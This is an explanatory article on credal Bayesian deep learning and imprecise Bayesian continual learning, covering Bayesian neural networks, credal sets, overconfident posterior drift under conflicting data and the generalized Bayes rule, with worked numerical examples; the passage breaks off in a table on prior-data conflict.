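# Credal Bayesian deep learning and imprecise Bayesian continual learning under conflicting data

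## Background: Bayesian neural networks, learning in sequence, and sets of probabilities

Credal Bayesian deep learning (CBDL) and imprecise Bayesian continual learning (IBCL) are methods for training neural networks under uncertainty. Both start from the Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each. CBDL and IBCL produce a set of these distributions, where ordinary Bayesian training produces only one. The spread of the set shows how much the answer depends on assumptions that the designer had little basis for choosing.

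In February 2023, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues proposed the method now known as CBDL in *Imprecise Bayesian Neural Networks*. The revised paper, renamed *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in October 2024. In May 2023, Pengyuan Lu, Michele Caprio, Eric Eaton and Insup Lee introduced IBCL, which extends the idea to networks that learn several tasks in a row. Their paper was first titled *Zero-Shot Task Preference Addressing Enabled by Imprecise Bayesian Continual Learning*, and a revision is titled *IBCL* (2023).

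Both methods address disagreement between sources of information. A prior may favor one region of the weights while the data favor another. Half of a training set may come from one process and half from a different one. A second task may require weights that perform badly on the first. In each case Bayes' rule still yields a single distribution, which can become increasingly concentrated around a compromise that fits none of the sources well.

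### The Bayesian neural network

In what follows, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases of a network, and $D$ for the training data, which consist of inputs $x$ and their outputs $y$. Bayesian training needs a prior and a likelihood. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over the possible weights before any data come in. Caprio and colleagues start from a common choice, a normal distribution centered on zero with the same variance for every weight, $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights were $\theta$. In classification, the network gives each class a probability for each input, and the likelihood is the product of the correct classes' probabilities over the training examples.

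Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

Weights have a high posterior density if they were plausible beforehand and fit the data. The denominator is the same for every $\theta$ and only makes the total probability equal one.

Users of a network rarely care about its weights. They want a prediction for a new input $\tilde{x}$, and the posterior predictive distribution supplies it by averaging the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior density:

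$$p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, D) = \int p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

In practice, a program draws several sets of weights from the posterior, runs the network once with each set and averages the outputs. Caprio and colleagues used 20 sets in their image experiments.

Very little guides the choice of $\sigma$, because nobody has an informed opinion about how large any particular weight in an image classifier should be. Reasonable choices therefore differ widely. *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library that includes a version of CBDL, uses priors with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0 for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.15 for the much larger ImageNet. The designer of an ordinary BNN has to pick one value.

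Nobody can calculate a neural network's posterior exactly, because the integral in the denominator runs over every possible setting of the weights. Variational inference instead approximates the posterior by the closest member of a simple family, usually independent Gaussians. "Closest" here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \int q(\theta) \log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid D)}\, d\theta$, which is zero when the approximation $Q$ matches the posterior $P$ and positive otherwise. Training then adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. A small network with 512 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output has 32,897 weights and biases, so independent Gaussians need 65,794 numbers, while a Gaussian that also recorded how the weights vary together would need more than 540 million. But the approximation loses those dependencies. It also tends to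 be too narrow, because the divergence increases sharply when $Q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but only slightly when $Q$ misses a region where the posterior has some. For the same reason, it often covers just one peak when the posterior has several separate ones.

### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, a network learns tasks in sequence, usually without full access to the data from earlier ones. Ordinary networks lose the ability to do an old task when trained on a new one, because training changes the same weights and nothing in the new data preserves their old values. This loss is commonly called catastrophic forgetting, the term used in *Facilitating Bayesian Continual Learning by Natural and Stein Gradients* (Chen, Diethe and Lawrence, 2019).

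Freezing the weights would prevent both forgetting and further learning. Any method therefore has to trade stability, the preservation of old knowledge, against plasticity, the capacity to acquire new knowledge. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-Off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* treats the two as conflicting objectives, and they do conflict whenever tasks share weights. There may be no single best balance, because one user of a network may care mostly about the oldest task and another about the newest. IBCL addresses this situation.

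Bayes' rule suggests a natural way to learn in sequence: use the posterior from each task as the prior for the next. Let $q_0(\theta)$ be the original prior, and let $\ell_1(\theta)$ and $\ell_2(\theta)$ be the likelihoods of the data from tasks 1 and 2. Then, leaving out the constants that make each total one,

$$q_1(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\, \ell_1(\theta), \qquad q_2(\theta) \propto q_1(\theta)\, \ell_2(\theta) \propto q_0(\theta)\, \ell_1(\theta)\, \ell_2(\theta)$$

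A learner would also get the last expression by updating on both datasets at once, provided that they are independent given $\theta$. For example, suppose that every possible bias of a coin is equally plausible at the start, and that a first batch of tosses gives 3 heads and 1 tail and a second gives 2 heads and 4 tails. Updating on each batch in turn gives the same posterior as updating once on 5 heads and 5 tails. The posterior after the first batch contains all of that batch's information about the bias, so the learner can then discard the batch.

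Neural networks fall short of this ideal. In *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, Henning, Cervera and colleagues point out that recursive and one-off updating agree in principle, but that recursive updating often leads to poor trade-offs between tasks because most models require approximate inference. The approximation made after task 1, including its errors, becomes the prior for task 2, and so on. The equations also assume that every task is further evidence about the same $\theta$, an assumption that better approximation would not remove.

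### Randomness and ignorance

Two coins can also illustrate the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose one coin has landed heads on half of ten thousand tosses, and a second, visibly bent coin has never been tossed. For the first coin, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. If we again assume that all biases are equally plausible for the bent coin, the predictive integral averages over them and also gives 0.5.

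If each coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads eight times, the estimate for the familiar coin barely moves, but the predictive probability of heads for the bent coin rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Both coins started at 0.5 for different reasons. Uncertainty about the familiar coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the process that produces the data, and more data will not remove it. Much of the uncertainty about the bent coin is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate.

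Caprio and colleagues base much of their case on this distinction, which they describe as one between indifference and ignorance. A single probability of 0.5 does not distinguish a person who knows that a coin is fair, and is therefore indifferent between heads and tails, from one who is ignorant about the coin. Before it makes a prediction, a BNN holds the relevant information, since its posterior over weights is wide when the data are few. The predictive integral then averages over this spread and leaves only one distribution over outputs. Several methods avoid this loss by comparing the individual draws before averaging them, but the spread they find still depends on the one prior that the designer chose.

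A flat prior still makes assumptions about an unknown quantity. Caprio and colleagues use the old example of a cube whose side is known only to be between 1 and 2 centimeters. A flat distribution over the side gives a 50 percent chance that the side is below 1.5 centimeters. The cube's volume is between 1 and 8 cubic centimeters, and a flat distribution over the volume gives only about a 34 percent chance of the same event, because a side of 1.5 centimeters corresponds to a volume of 3.375 cubic centimeters. The two priors describe the same ignorance but give different probabilities, so at least one of them contains information that nobody had.

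### Credal sets

The proposal is to use a credal set instead of choosing a single distribution. A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all treated as plausible. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For the bent coin, the set might include every probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, while for the familiar coin it contains only 0.5.

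CBDL and IBCL use finitely generated credal sets, which consist of all the weighted averages of a finite list of distributions $P_1, \dots, P_k$:

$$Q = \beta_1 P_1 + \dots + \beta_k P_k, \qquad \beta_j \ge 0, \quad \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_k = 1$$

The extreme elements of a credal set are the members that are not weighted averages of other members. With three classes, each distribution, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), is a point in a triangle, and five well-separated points span a pentagon. The credal set is the pentagon, including its interior, and the extreme elements are its corners.

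Any event $A$ now has a range of probabilities. Its lower probability $\underline{P}(A)$ is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and its upper probability $\overline{P}(A)$ is the largest. They satisfy $\overline{P}(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. Although the set has infinitely many members, the extreme elements alone determine these bounds. Every other member is a weighted average of the extreme elements, so the probability it gives $A$ is the same weighted average of theirs and lies between the smallest and largest of them. This makes the approach practical for neural networks, where each extreme element requires training another network.

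For the bent coin, heads and tails each have a lower probability of 0.1. Under a single distribution, a low probability for heads would force a high one for tails. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) regard this constraint as a basic defect of ordinary probability as a way to represent ignorance, because someone with little information may reasonably commit to neither outcome.

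A standard example uses two Gaussians, $P_1$ with mean −2 and $P_2$ with mean +2, both with standard deviation 1, to represent two opinions about a single network weight. The probability that the weight is positive is about 0.02 under $P_1$ and about 0.98 under $P_2$, and these are also the lower and upper probabilities for the whole set. The members in between are mixtures with two humps, one at −2 and one at +2, whose relative heights shift as the mixture weights $\beta$ change. The set therefore includes every balance between "near −2" and "near +2", but it does not include a single bell curve centered on 0, which is the confident compromise that a single posterior can reach when its evidence conflicts.

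One further tool turns a distribution into a region of likely values. The highest density region at level $1-\alpha$ is the smallest region that holds at least that share of the probability. For a distribution $P$ with density $p$ it has the form

$$R_\alpha(P) = \{\omega : p(\omega) \ge p^\alpha\}$$

where $p^\alpha$ is the largest threshold for which the region still has probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $P_1$ the 95 percent region runs from about −3.96 to −0.04. The region need not be in one piece: for the half-and-half mixture of $P_1$ and $P_2$, the 50 percent region consists of two separate intervals, one around each hump. A credal set has an analogous region, the imprecise highest density region, which is the smallest region to which every member gives at least the stated probability.

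### Where the idea comes from, and what the set stands for

Sets of probabilities are much older than deep learning. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed credal sets in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and the statistician Peter Walley treated lower and upper probabilities in detail in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The idea was also established in machine learning before CBDL. In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman describe it as a generalization of Bayesian inference that replaces the single prior with a set of candidate priors and updates each one by Bayes' rule.

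Such a set can be interpreted in more than one way. Walley explained lower and upper probabilities through betting. The lower probability of rain is the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the same person would sell one. The person declines to trade at prices between the two. This interpretation does not require a hidden correct probability to exist.

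Caprio and colleagues adopt a different view, Bayesian sensitivity analysis. It assumes that every problem has one correct and precise probability model, but that people may not know precisely which one it is. Its own literature calls this assumption the "dogma of ideal precision". The members of a credal set are then candidates for that model. The analyst works through all of them and reports the range of answers as an interval, unless the answers agree, in which case the choice of prior did not matter.

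This choice affects what CBDL can guarantee. Its robustness argument depends on the credal set being close to the truth, which only makes sense if a true distribution exists. The range of answers is sure to include the correct one only if the correct model lies in the set. Caprio and colleagues accept that the designer must still supply plausible priors and likelihoods, and they suggest that two to five of each will usually be enough to hedge against a bad choice. For a network with tens of thousands of weights, that is a very small sample of the priors someone might have picked, and whether the truth lies anywhere near their convex hull is an empirical question.

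## How a single posterior grows confident in the wrong answer when data conflict

Sources of information can conflict in three ways. In a prior-data conflict, the prior assigned low probability to the observed data. In a task conflict, successive tasks call for different parameter values. In the third, a single dataset mixes examples from several processes, with no record of which process produced each one.

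More data usually resolves a conflict between the data and the prior, but not a conflict within the data. Take an unknown mean with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and measurements whose noise has variance 1. One measurement of 10 gives a posterior with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71. Its 95 percent interval, from 3.6 to 6.4, excludes both the prior mean and the measurement, and it is as wide as it would have been had the measurement been 0. With fifty measurements averaging 10, the posterior mean is 9.80 and the prior hardly matters. But if half of the measurements come from one process and half from another, more measurements only narrow the posterior around a compromise between the two. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) notes that, in models with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, but more data generally does not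 correct a wrong model. A neural network can have about as many parameters as training examples, so its prior may also continue to matter as data accumulate.

### Two tasks and one mean

The same model can learn two tasks in a row. Task 1 supplies 50 observations averaging +2, and task 2 supplies 50 averaging −2. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the posterior after $n$ observations is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\theta)^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}(n+1)\,\theta^2 + \theta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \text{constant}$$

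which describes a normal distribution with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The observed values appear only in the term $\theta\sum y_i$, which determines the posterior's center. The width comes from the coefficient of $\theta^2$, which is the number of observations plus one for the prior.

| Stage | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
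|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0 | 1 |
| After task 1, averaging +2 | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| After task 2, averaging −2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After task 2, had it averaged +2 | 1.98 | 0.10 |

The last two rows have the same standard deviation, although the tasks agree perfectly in one case and contradict each other in the other. When the tasks conflict, the posterior moves to a compromise value while its stated uncertainty shrinks, which is called overconfident parameter drift. Its final 95 percent interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.20, and each task's average lies 20 posterior standard deviations from the center. The model's 95 percent interval for a new observation runs from −1.97 to 1.97, but about half of the observations fall outside it if each task's observations scatter normally around its average.

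The order of the data does not affect exact Bayesian updating, so a conflict between tasks poses the same problem as a mixture of sources. In practice, though, a designer who knows the task boundaries can use them.

The conflict does affect the denominator of Bayes' rule. After task 1, the model predicts that the average of the next 50 observations will be near 1.96, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The actual average, −2, is about 20 standard deviations away. Its predictive density is therefore tiny, but this density goes into the denominator, which only rescales the posterior. An analyst who compared each batch with the prediction before updating would catch the conflict. But the posterior contains no record of it, and in sequential learning the posterior may be all that passes to the next task.

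The constant width depends on the assumption that the noise variance is known. A model that also estimated the noise would put its variance near 5 instead of 1, and the standard deviation for $\theta$ would rise to about 0.22, but the center would still be 0. The model would also treat the disagreement as noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty, even though knowing which task each point came from would remove most of that uncertainty. Starting from several priors is not enough either, because unit-variance priors with moderately different means would all give posteriors centered close to 0 after these 100 points.

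Something similar holds approximately for neural networks. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (Kessler, Cobb and colleagues, 2023) derives an update for a single weight by treating the network as linear near its current weights and the loss as quadratic. Each new example with input $x$ and output $y$ raises the weight's precision, the inverse of its variance, by $g(x)^2/\sigma^2$, where $g(x)$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The output $y$ affects the mean but not the precision. In a full nonlinear network, $y$ also affects the posterior's width because the curvature of the likelihood varies with the weights, but contradictory data do not necessarily widen the posterior.

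### Why the posterior settles on the closest wrong value

The example is a case of a general result about misspecification, in which the true data-generating process lies outside the model. Suppose that independent observations come from a distribution $g$, and that no $\theta$ makes the model's distribution $p_\theta$ equal to $g$. For two candidate values $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ and a large sample,

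$$\log\frac{p(\theta_a \mid D)}{p(\theta_b \mid D)} \approx \log\frac{p(\theta_a)}{p(\theta_b)} + n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta_b}) - \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_{\theta_a})\big]$$

Any fixed difference in the brackets is multiplied by $n$, so as $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on the value whose distribution is closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because only the difference between the two divergences matters, a value can receive nearly all the probability even if it fits the data badly, as long as every other value fits worse.

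In the two-task example, $g$ is an equal mixture of normal distributions centered on +2 and −2. The closest value is the overall mean, 0, and over 100 observations the likelihood favors it over +2 by a factor of $e^{200}$. Yet the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 0, where observations are scarce. Its density there is 0.40, against 0.05 for the true mixture. This happens because the truth comes first in the divergence, whereas variational inference puts the approximation first. With the truth first, the divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to data that do occur, as a curve centered on +2 does to every observation from task 2. A curve centered on 0 fits both groups poorly, but neither as badly as the curve at +2 fits task 2.

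Jewson traces the result through Berk (1966) and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012). Under regularity conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model still approaches a normal distribution around the closest value, but its width no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. The estimate's correct large-sample variance is the "sandwich" covariance, which *Variational bagging* (2025) writes as $V^{-1} D V^{-1}$, divided here by $n$. $V$ measures the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, and $D$ measures the variance of the log-likelihood's gradient. The two are equal when the model is correct. In the example, $V = 1$ and $D = 5$, so if each point comes at random from one of the two sources, the estimate has variance $5/n$ while the posterior's variance is about $1/n$. A nominal 95 percent interval would then contain the closest value only about 62 percent of the time.

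With exactly 50 points from each task, the pooled average varies less. A standard deviation of 0.10 is then about right for the pooled mean, but the pooled mean is the wrong quantity to estimate.

The remedies that Jewson reviews also divide this way. Some remedies raise the likelihood to a power $w$ below 1, which gives the data less weight against the prior. In the example, $w = 0.2$ widens the posterior to a standard deviation of about 0.22, close to the sandwich value, but leaves it centered on 0. Others replace the log-likelihood with a loss that is less sensitive to outlying observations. One such loss, the squared distance between the true density and the model's density, has two minima here, near +1.9 and −1.9, so the posterior would have two peaks. That looks much better, although variational inference with a single Gaussian would probably keep only one peak. The scale of the new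 loss also needs calibration, because multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width of the posterior without moving the minima of the loss.

Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving, and warns that even very complex models can be misspecified. Unlike the single mean, neural networks receive inputs, so one set of weights can give both sets of answers if the inputs for the two tasks look different. Poor performance on an old task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks conflict.

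### Forgetting through conflict and forgetting through approximation

Researchers usually measure forgetting by accuracy. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, gives the standard score, backward transfer, which is the average over earlier tasks of the accuracy after all training minus the accuracy right after learning that task. A strongly negative score means the network has become much less accurate on earlier tasks. This drop can have at least two very different causes, which the score does not distinguish.

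Kessler and colleagues generate data around −1 for task 1 and around +1 for task 2, and fit a single mean by exact Bayesian updates, one observation at a time. With 110 observations per task, the estimate first settles near −1 and then drifts to about 0. With 20 observations from task 1 and 200 from task 2, the pooled average is about +0.82, so the estimate fits the larger task fairly well and the smaller one very badly. They conclude that a misspecified model can forget even when inference is exact. Using their update for linearized networks, they argue that imbalance between tasks also causes forgetting there, because the data term outweighs the prior when the current task is larger. They also point out that a designer would need data from every task in advance to verify that one model suits them all, which continual learning usually rules out.

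*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concludes that exact Bayesian updates do not forget, which seems to contradict the result above but is compatible with it. The paper defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in the learner's own predictions about future data, separate from accuracy and from changes of belief that new evidence justifies. By that definition, the move from 1.96 to 0 involves no forgetting, because the final posterior still contains everything task 1 had to contribute about $\theta$ under the model. The error is in the model. This is a good reason to call the phenomenon drift, though the distinction is little help to someone who needs the network to perform task 1.

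The other cause is approximation. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Variational Continual Learning*, made the sequential form of Bayes' rule practical for neural networks by applying variational inference at every step. For task $t$, training looks for the distribution $q_t$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_t}\big[\log p(y_t^{(n)} \mid \theta, x_t^{(n)})\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1})$$

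The sum rewards a good fit to the new task, and the divergence penalizes departures from the previous approximate posterior $q_{t-1}$. The penalty is large for changing weights that earlier tasks determined precisely, while uncertain weights can change freely. Nguyen and colleagues use independent Gaussians for $q_t$. To limit accumulated approximation error, they add a coreset, a small store of old examples on which the network trains again before making predictions.

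In its original tests, the method averaged 90 percent accuracy on ten versions of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, each with its pixels scrambled differently, compared with 82 to 86 percent for three competing methods. It reached 97.0 percent on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five two-digit tasks. That network had a separate output layer, or head, for each task, and the experimenters specified the task at test time. Kessler and colleagues later ran the method on a harder version, in which the network must choose among all ten digits without knowing the task, and accuracy fell to 33 percent. Suitable weights exist, since an ordinary network can learn to tell ten digits apart, so the failure lies in what the approximate posterior passes from one task to the next.

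Farquhar and Gal (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, had already found signs of this. They compared methods that carry old tasks forward in the prior with methods that return to the original prior and recreate the old data from stored examples or a generative model. On Split MNIST with a single head, variational continual learning with a coreset of 40 digits per task performed exactly as well as training with the coreset alone, so the prior inherited from earlier tasks contributed nothing. Their uncertainty measurements are even more relevant to conflicting data. For each of the five tasks, they measured how much the network's predictions varied with its weights, expecting low values for tasks it had seen and high values for the others. After the first task, variational continual learning no longer separated seen tasks from unseen ones, while their alternative, which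 trained on digits from generative models of the old tasks, still separated them.

Kessler and colleagues then tried to remove the approximation by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a posterior by simulating motion across its surface. In the long run, the samples follow the true posterior. They used five tasks with two-dimensional inputs, and in each task a small network with 10 hidden units had to separate circles from squares. The same network classified every test point correctly when trained on all five tasks together, so the tasks did not conflict. For each task, they ran 20 sampling chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps and continued for another 10,000. The next task needs a prior with a density, so they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior.

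Across ten random seeds, the network still forgot earlier tasks. It did not do much better than variational continual learning with one head, and it did clearly worse than the version with a head for each task. Results were similar on a second set of five toy tasks. The sampling seems to have worked, since the chains converged and weights drawn from the fitted mixture performed the current task as well as the original samples did. Kessler and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the fitting step, which removed probability from regions of the weights that later tasks needed. The experiment therefore shows that passing on a posterior accurately is very hard even with 10 hidden units, but it does not test exact sequential inference. This is discouraging for any method that relies on passing on posteriors in larger networks, whether it uses one prior or several.

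### Separate parameters for separate tasks

One response to task conflict is to stop using a single set of parameters for every task. Kessler and colleagues propose Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning (ProtoCL), which moves Bayesian inference from the weights to a much smaller model of the classes. An ordinary neural network converts each image into a short vector. ProtoCL assumes that the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution around a center, the class's prototype. It uses Bayes' rule to update a distribution over each center and over the class frequencies, and these updates have exact formulas. To stop the image network from drifting, ProtoCL stores 200 examples per task and mixes them into later training.

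On the ten-digit version of Split MNIST, ProtoCL reached 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 53.0 percent for variational continual learning with a coreset and 92.9 percent for the strongest earlier Bayesian method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 divided into tasks, it reached 55.8 percent against that method's 50.9, and trained in 384 seconds instead of 44,434. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, it reached 24.0 percent against 20.0, so it still misclassified most images.

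ProtoCL's uncertainty has the same limitation as the single mean, because each center's precision grows with the number of examples in its class, whether or not they agree. ProtoCL avoids the compromise because different classes have different centers. But if two sources disagreed about what belongs to the same class, their examples would share one center, and the disagreement would not affect its precision.

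Posterior meta-replay, the method that Henning and colleagues propose, keeps a separate posterior over the weights for each task. In the two-task example, one posterior would be centered on 1.96 and the other on −1.96, each with a standard deviation of 0.14. Storing a full posterior for every task would take a lot of memory, so a second network, called a hypernetwork, takes a short learned vector that identifies the task and outputs the parameters of that task's posterior. When a new task arrives, training penalizes changes to the posteriors that the hypernetwork produces for earlier tasks. In the image experiments, the hypernetwork and its task vectors together had fewer parameters than the network whose weights they described.

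On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, the average accuracies in percent were:

| Method | Right after each task | After all five tasks | After all five, task identity withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning, one head per task | 95.8 | 61.1 | 16.0 |
| Posterior meta-replay, Gaussian version | 95.6 | 95.4 | 61.9 |

Variational continual learning mastered each task and then forgot much of it, while posterior meta-replay forgot almost nothing. However, posterior meta-replay has difficulty choosing the right posterior when the task isn't given. Henning and colleagues pick the one whose prediction for the input has the lowest entropy, meaning the least spread over the classes. On Split MNIST, this lowered accuracy from 99.7 percent with the task given to 71.7 percent. Five separate networks did no better, at 68.4 percent, so the hypernetwork does not explain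 the drop. Using 100 images from the same task to choose each posterior restored accuracy to 99.7 percent.

This approach handles task conflict well with ordinary, precise probabilities, and credal methods should be compared against it. But it needs known task boundaries during training and inputs that identify the task afterwards. If two tasks label the same images differently, both posteriors may be confident about those images, and entropy is not a sound basis for choosing between them. The approach also fails on an unlabeled mixture of sources. *IBCL* rejects learning each task in isolation and keeps the sequential update because it assumes the tasks are similar.

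### A prior in conflict with the data

Separate posteriors do not help when the prior is the problem. The most direct test of this in BNNs is a small experiment in a 2023 conference poster by Marquardt, Rodemann and Augustin, *An Empirical Study of Prior-Data Conflicts in Bayesian Neural Networks*. To create a problem whose true weights they knew, they trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 100 units on a simple curve, then used its outputs, plus a little noise, as a new dataset of 30,000 observations. Many of this network's weights were far from zero.

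They then trained two BNNs on the new data by variational inference. One had the usual prior, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, and the other had a prior of the same width centered on the true weights. The BNN with the accurate prior fitted the data well, while the one with the zero-centered prior captured the shape of the curve poorly, yet their posterior variances were similar. Marquardt, Rodemann and Augustin (2023) report in the conference abstract that under conflict the posterior means lay between the prior's center and the values the data supported, with an "unreasonably low posterior variance". Changing the width of the prior gave similar results. The single measurement of 10 showed the same pattern, but this network has roughly 10,600 weights and biases.

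The researchers call their results preliminary, and the results could have other explanations. Variational inference alone could have made the posteriors too narrow. A network can also compute the same function with many different weight settings, for example after swapping two hidden units, so weights far from one known solution may be close to another. The study also covers only one artificial curve.

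Marquardt and colleagues also tried a minimal version of the credal approach. They merged the regions of likely outputs from the two BNNs, and the merged region was wider where the two disagreed. However, one of the two priors was centered on the true weights, which a designer knows only in a simulation. If both priors had been badly placed but happened to agree, the merged region could have been as narrow and as wrong as the region from either BNN alone.

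## How a set of priors is updated, and when it widens

Marquardt and colleagues trained two BNNs separately and merged their regions of likely outputs afterwards. Imprecise probability has a general rule for working with several priors: apply Bayes' rule to every member of the set and keep all the results. Walley called it the generalized Bayes rule. For an event $A$, such as "this weight is positive", and data $D$, Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, write the updated bounds as

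$$\underline{P}(A \mid D) = \inf_{P} \frac{P(A \cap D)}{P(D)}, \qquad \overline{P}(A \mid D) = \sup_{P} \frac{P(A \cap D)}{P(D)}$$

where $P$ ranges over the whole set. The ratios make sense as long as every member gives the data some positive probability.

Walley derived the rule from coherence, a requirement that a person's betting prices before and after the data fit together, but he did not regard it as compulsory. *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter, 2013) recounts that Walley listed twelve reasons why the rule might be inapplicable or unhelpful, and that he saw a role for other rules because this one often gives indeterminate answers.

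### Updating the extreme elements

A credal set usually has infinitely many members, so nobody can update them one at a time. With a single likelihood $\ell(\theta)$, updating the extreme elements is enough, although the reason is less obvious than it was for the bounds before updating, because the denominator of Bayes' rule changes with the prior. Let $m_j = \int \ell(\theta)\, p_j(\theta)\, d\theta$ be the probability that prior $P_j$ gave the observed data. If the prior is a mixture with weights $\beta_j$, its posterior is

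$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{\sum_j \beta_j\, p_j(\theta)\, \ell(\theta)}{\sum_i \beta_i m_i} = \sum_j \beta_j'\, p_j(\theta \mid D), \qquad \beta_j' = \frac{\beta_j m_j}{\sum_i \beta_i m_i}$$

The posterior of a mixture is therefore a mixture of the posteriors, with more weight on those whose priors predicted the data well. Any posterior weights $\beta'$ can be obtained by choosing prior weights $\beta_j$ proportional to $\beta_j'/m_j$, so the updated set is exactly the convex hull of the updated extreme elements. Predictions for a new input are averages over the posterior, so the set of predictive distributions is also the convex hull of those given by the updated extreme elements.

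The two opinions about a network weight from earlier were normal distributions centered on −2 and +2 with standard deviation 1. A measurement of 2 with noise variance 1 updates them to normal distributions centered on 0 and 2 with variance 0.5. The bounds on the probability that the weight is positive move from 0.02 and 0.98 to 0.50 and 0.998. The measurement had about 55 times the density under the prior centered on +2 as under the other, so an equal mixture of the two priors becomes a mixture of 98 percent the posterior centered on 2 and 2 percent the posterior centered on 0. This change in proportions doesn't affect the bounds, because the posterior centered on 0 is still a corner of the set.

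### Mixing likelihoods

CBDL also allows a set of likelihoods. Caprio and colleagues describe it as an infinite ensemble with one network for every pair of prior and likelihood, and say that only the extreme pairs need to be computed. Whether using only the extreme pairs is exact depends on how one defines a mixture of two likelihoods.

Suppose that an instrument measures $\theta$ with normal noise of variance 1 and adds a constant offset, which is +2 under likelihood $\ell_1$ and −2 under likelihood $\ell_2$. A mixture can apply to the dataset as a whole:

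$$\gamma\, \ell_1(D \mid \theta) + (1-\gamma)\, \ell_2(D \mid \theta)$$

This describes an instrument with the same unknown offset throughout. The algebra above still works. Each combination of prior $j$ and likelihood $k$ gets a weight proportional to $\beta_j \gamma_k m_{jk}$, so every posterior lies in the hull of the updated extreme pairs. The hull may include distributions that no single pair produces, but the corners, which determine the bounds, are all actual posteriors.

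Alternatively, the mixture can apply to each observation separately:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[\gamma\, \ell_1(y_i \mid \theta) + (1-\gamma)\, \ell_2(y_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here the offset may differ between observations. Multiplying out the product gives $2^n$ terms, one for each way of assigning the observations to the two likelihoods. The extreme pairs cover only the two assignments that give every observation the same offset.

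The difference can be large. With a $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior and 50 observations around +2 and 50 around −2, as in the two-task example, the posterior is centered on −1.98 under $\ell_1$ and on +1.98 under $\ell_2$, both with standard deviation 0.10. Every member of their hull gives almost no probability to $\theta$ between −1 and 1. But the observation-by-observation mixture with $\gamma = 0.5$ has a posterior centered close to 0, because $\theta = 0$ explains both groups of data when each observation can have either offset. If the examples come from two processes, every member of a hull built from the extreme pairs can therefore give almost no probability to the correct value. The exact result covers doubt about which process produced the whole dataset, not datasets that mix processes.

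### When prior-data conflict widens the interval

Walley gave sensitivity to prior-data conflict as one of the main reasons for using imprecise probabilities. The range of answers should grow when the data contradict the prior and stay narrow when the two agree. In *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, Walter and Augustin found that a large class of popular models, as originally proposed, does not behave this way.

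Ten tosses of a coin are enough to show the problem. A standard prior for the probability of heads, the Beta distribution, has two settings: a prior guess $y_0$, and a strength $n_0$ that counts how many imaginary tosses the guess is worth. After $n$ real tosses with a fraction $\bar{y}$ of heads, the posterior mean, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss, is

$$\frac{n_0\, y_0 + n\, \bar{y}}{n_0 + n}$$

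Let the prior guess range from 0.4 to 0.6. The table gives the resulting range for the next toss.

| Prior strength $n_0$ | 5 heads in 10 tosses | 10 heads in 10 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 0.456 to 0.544 (width 0.089) | 0.733 to 0.822 (width 0.089) |
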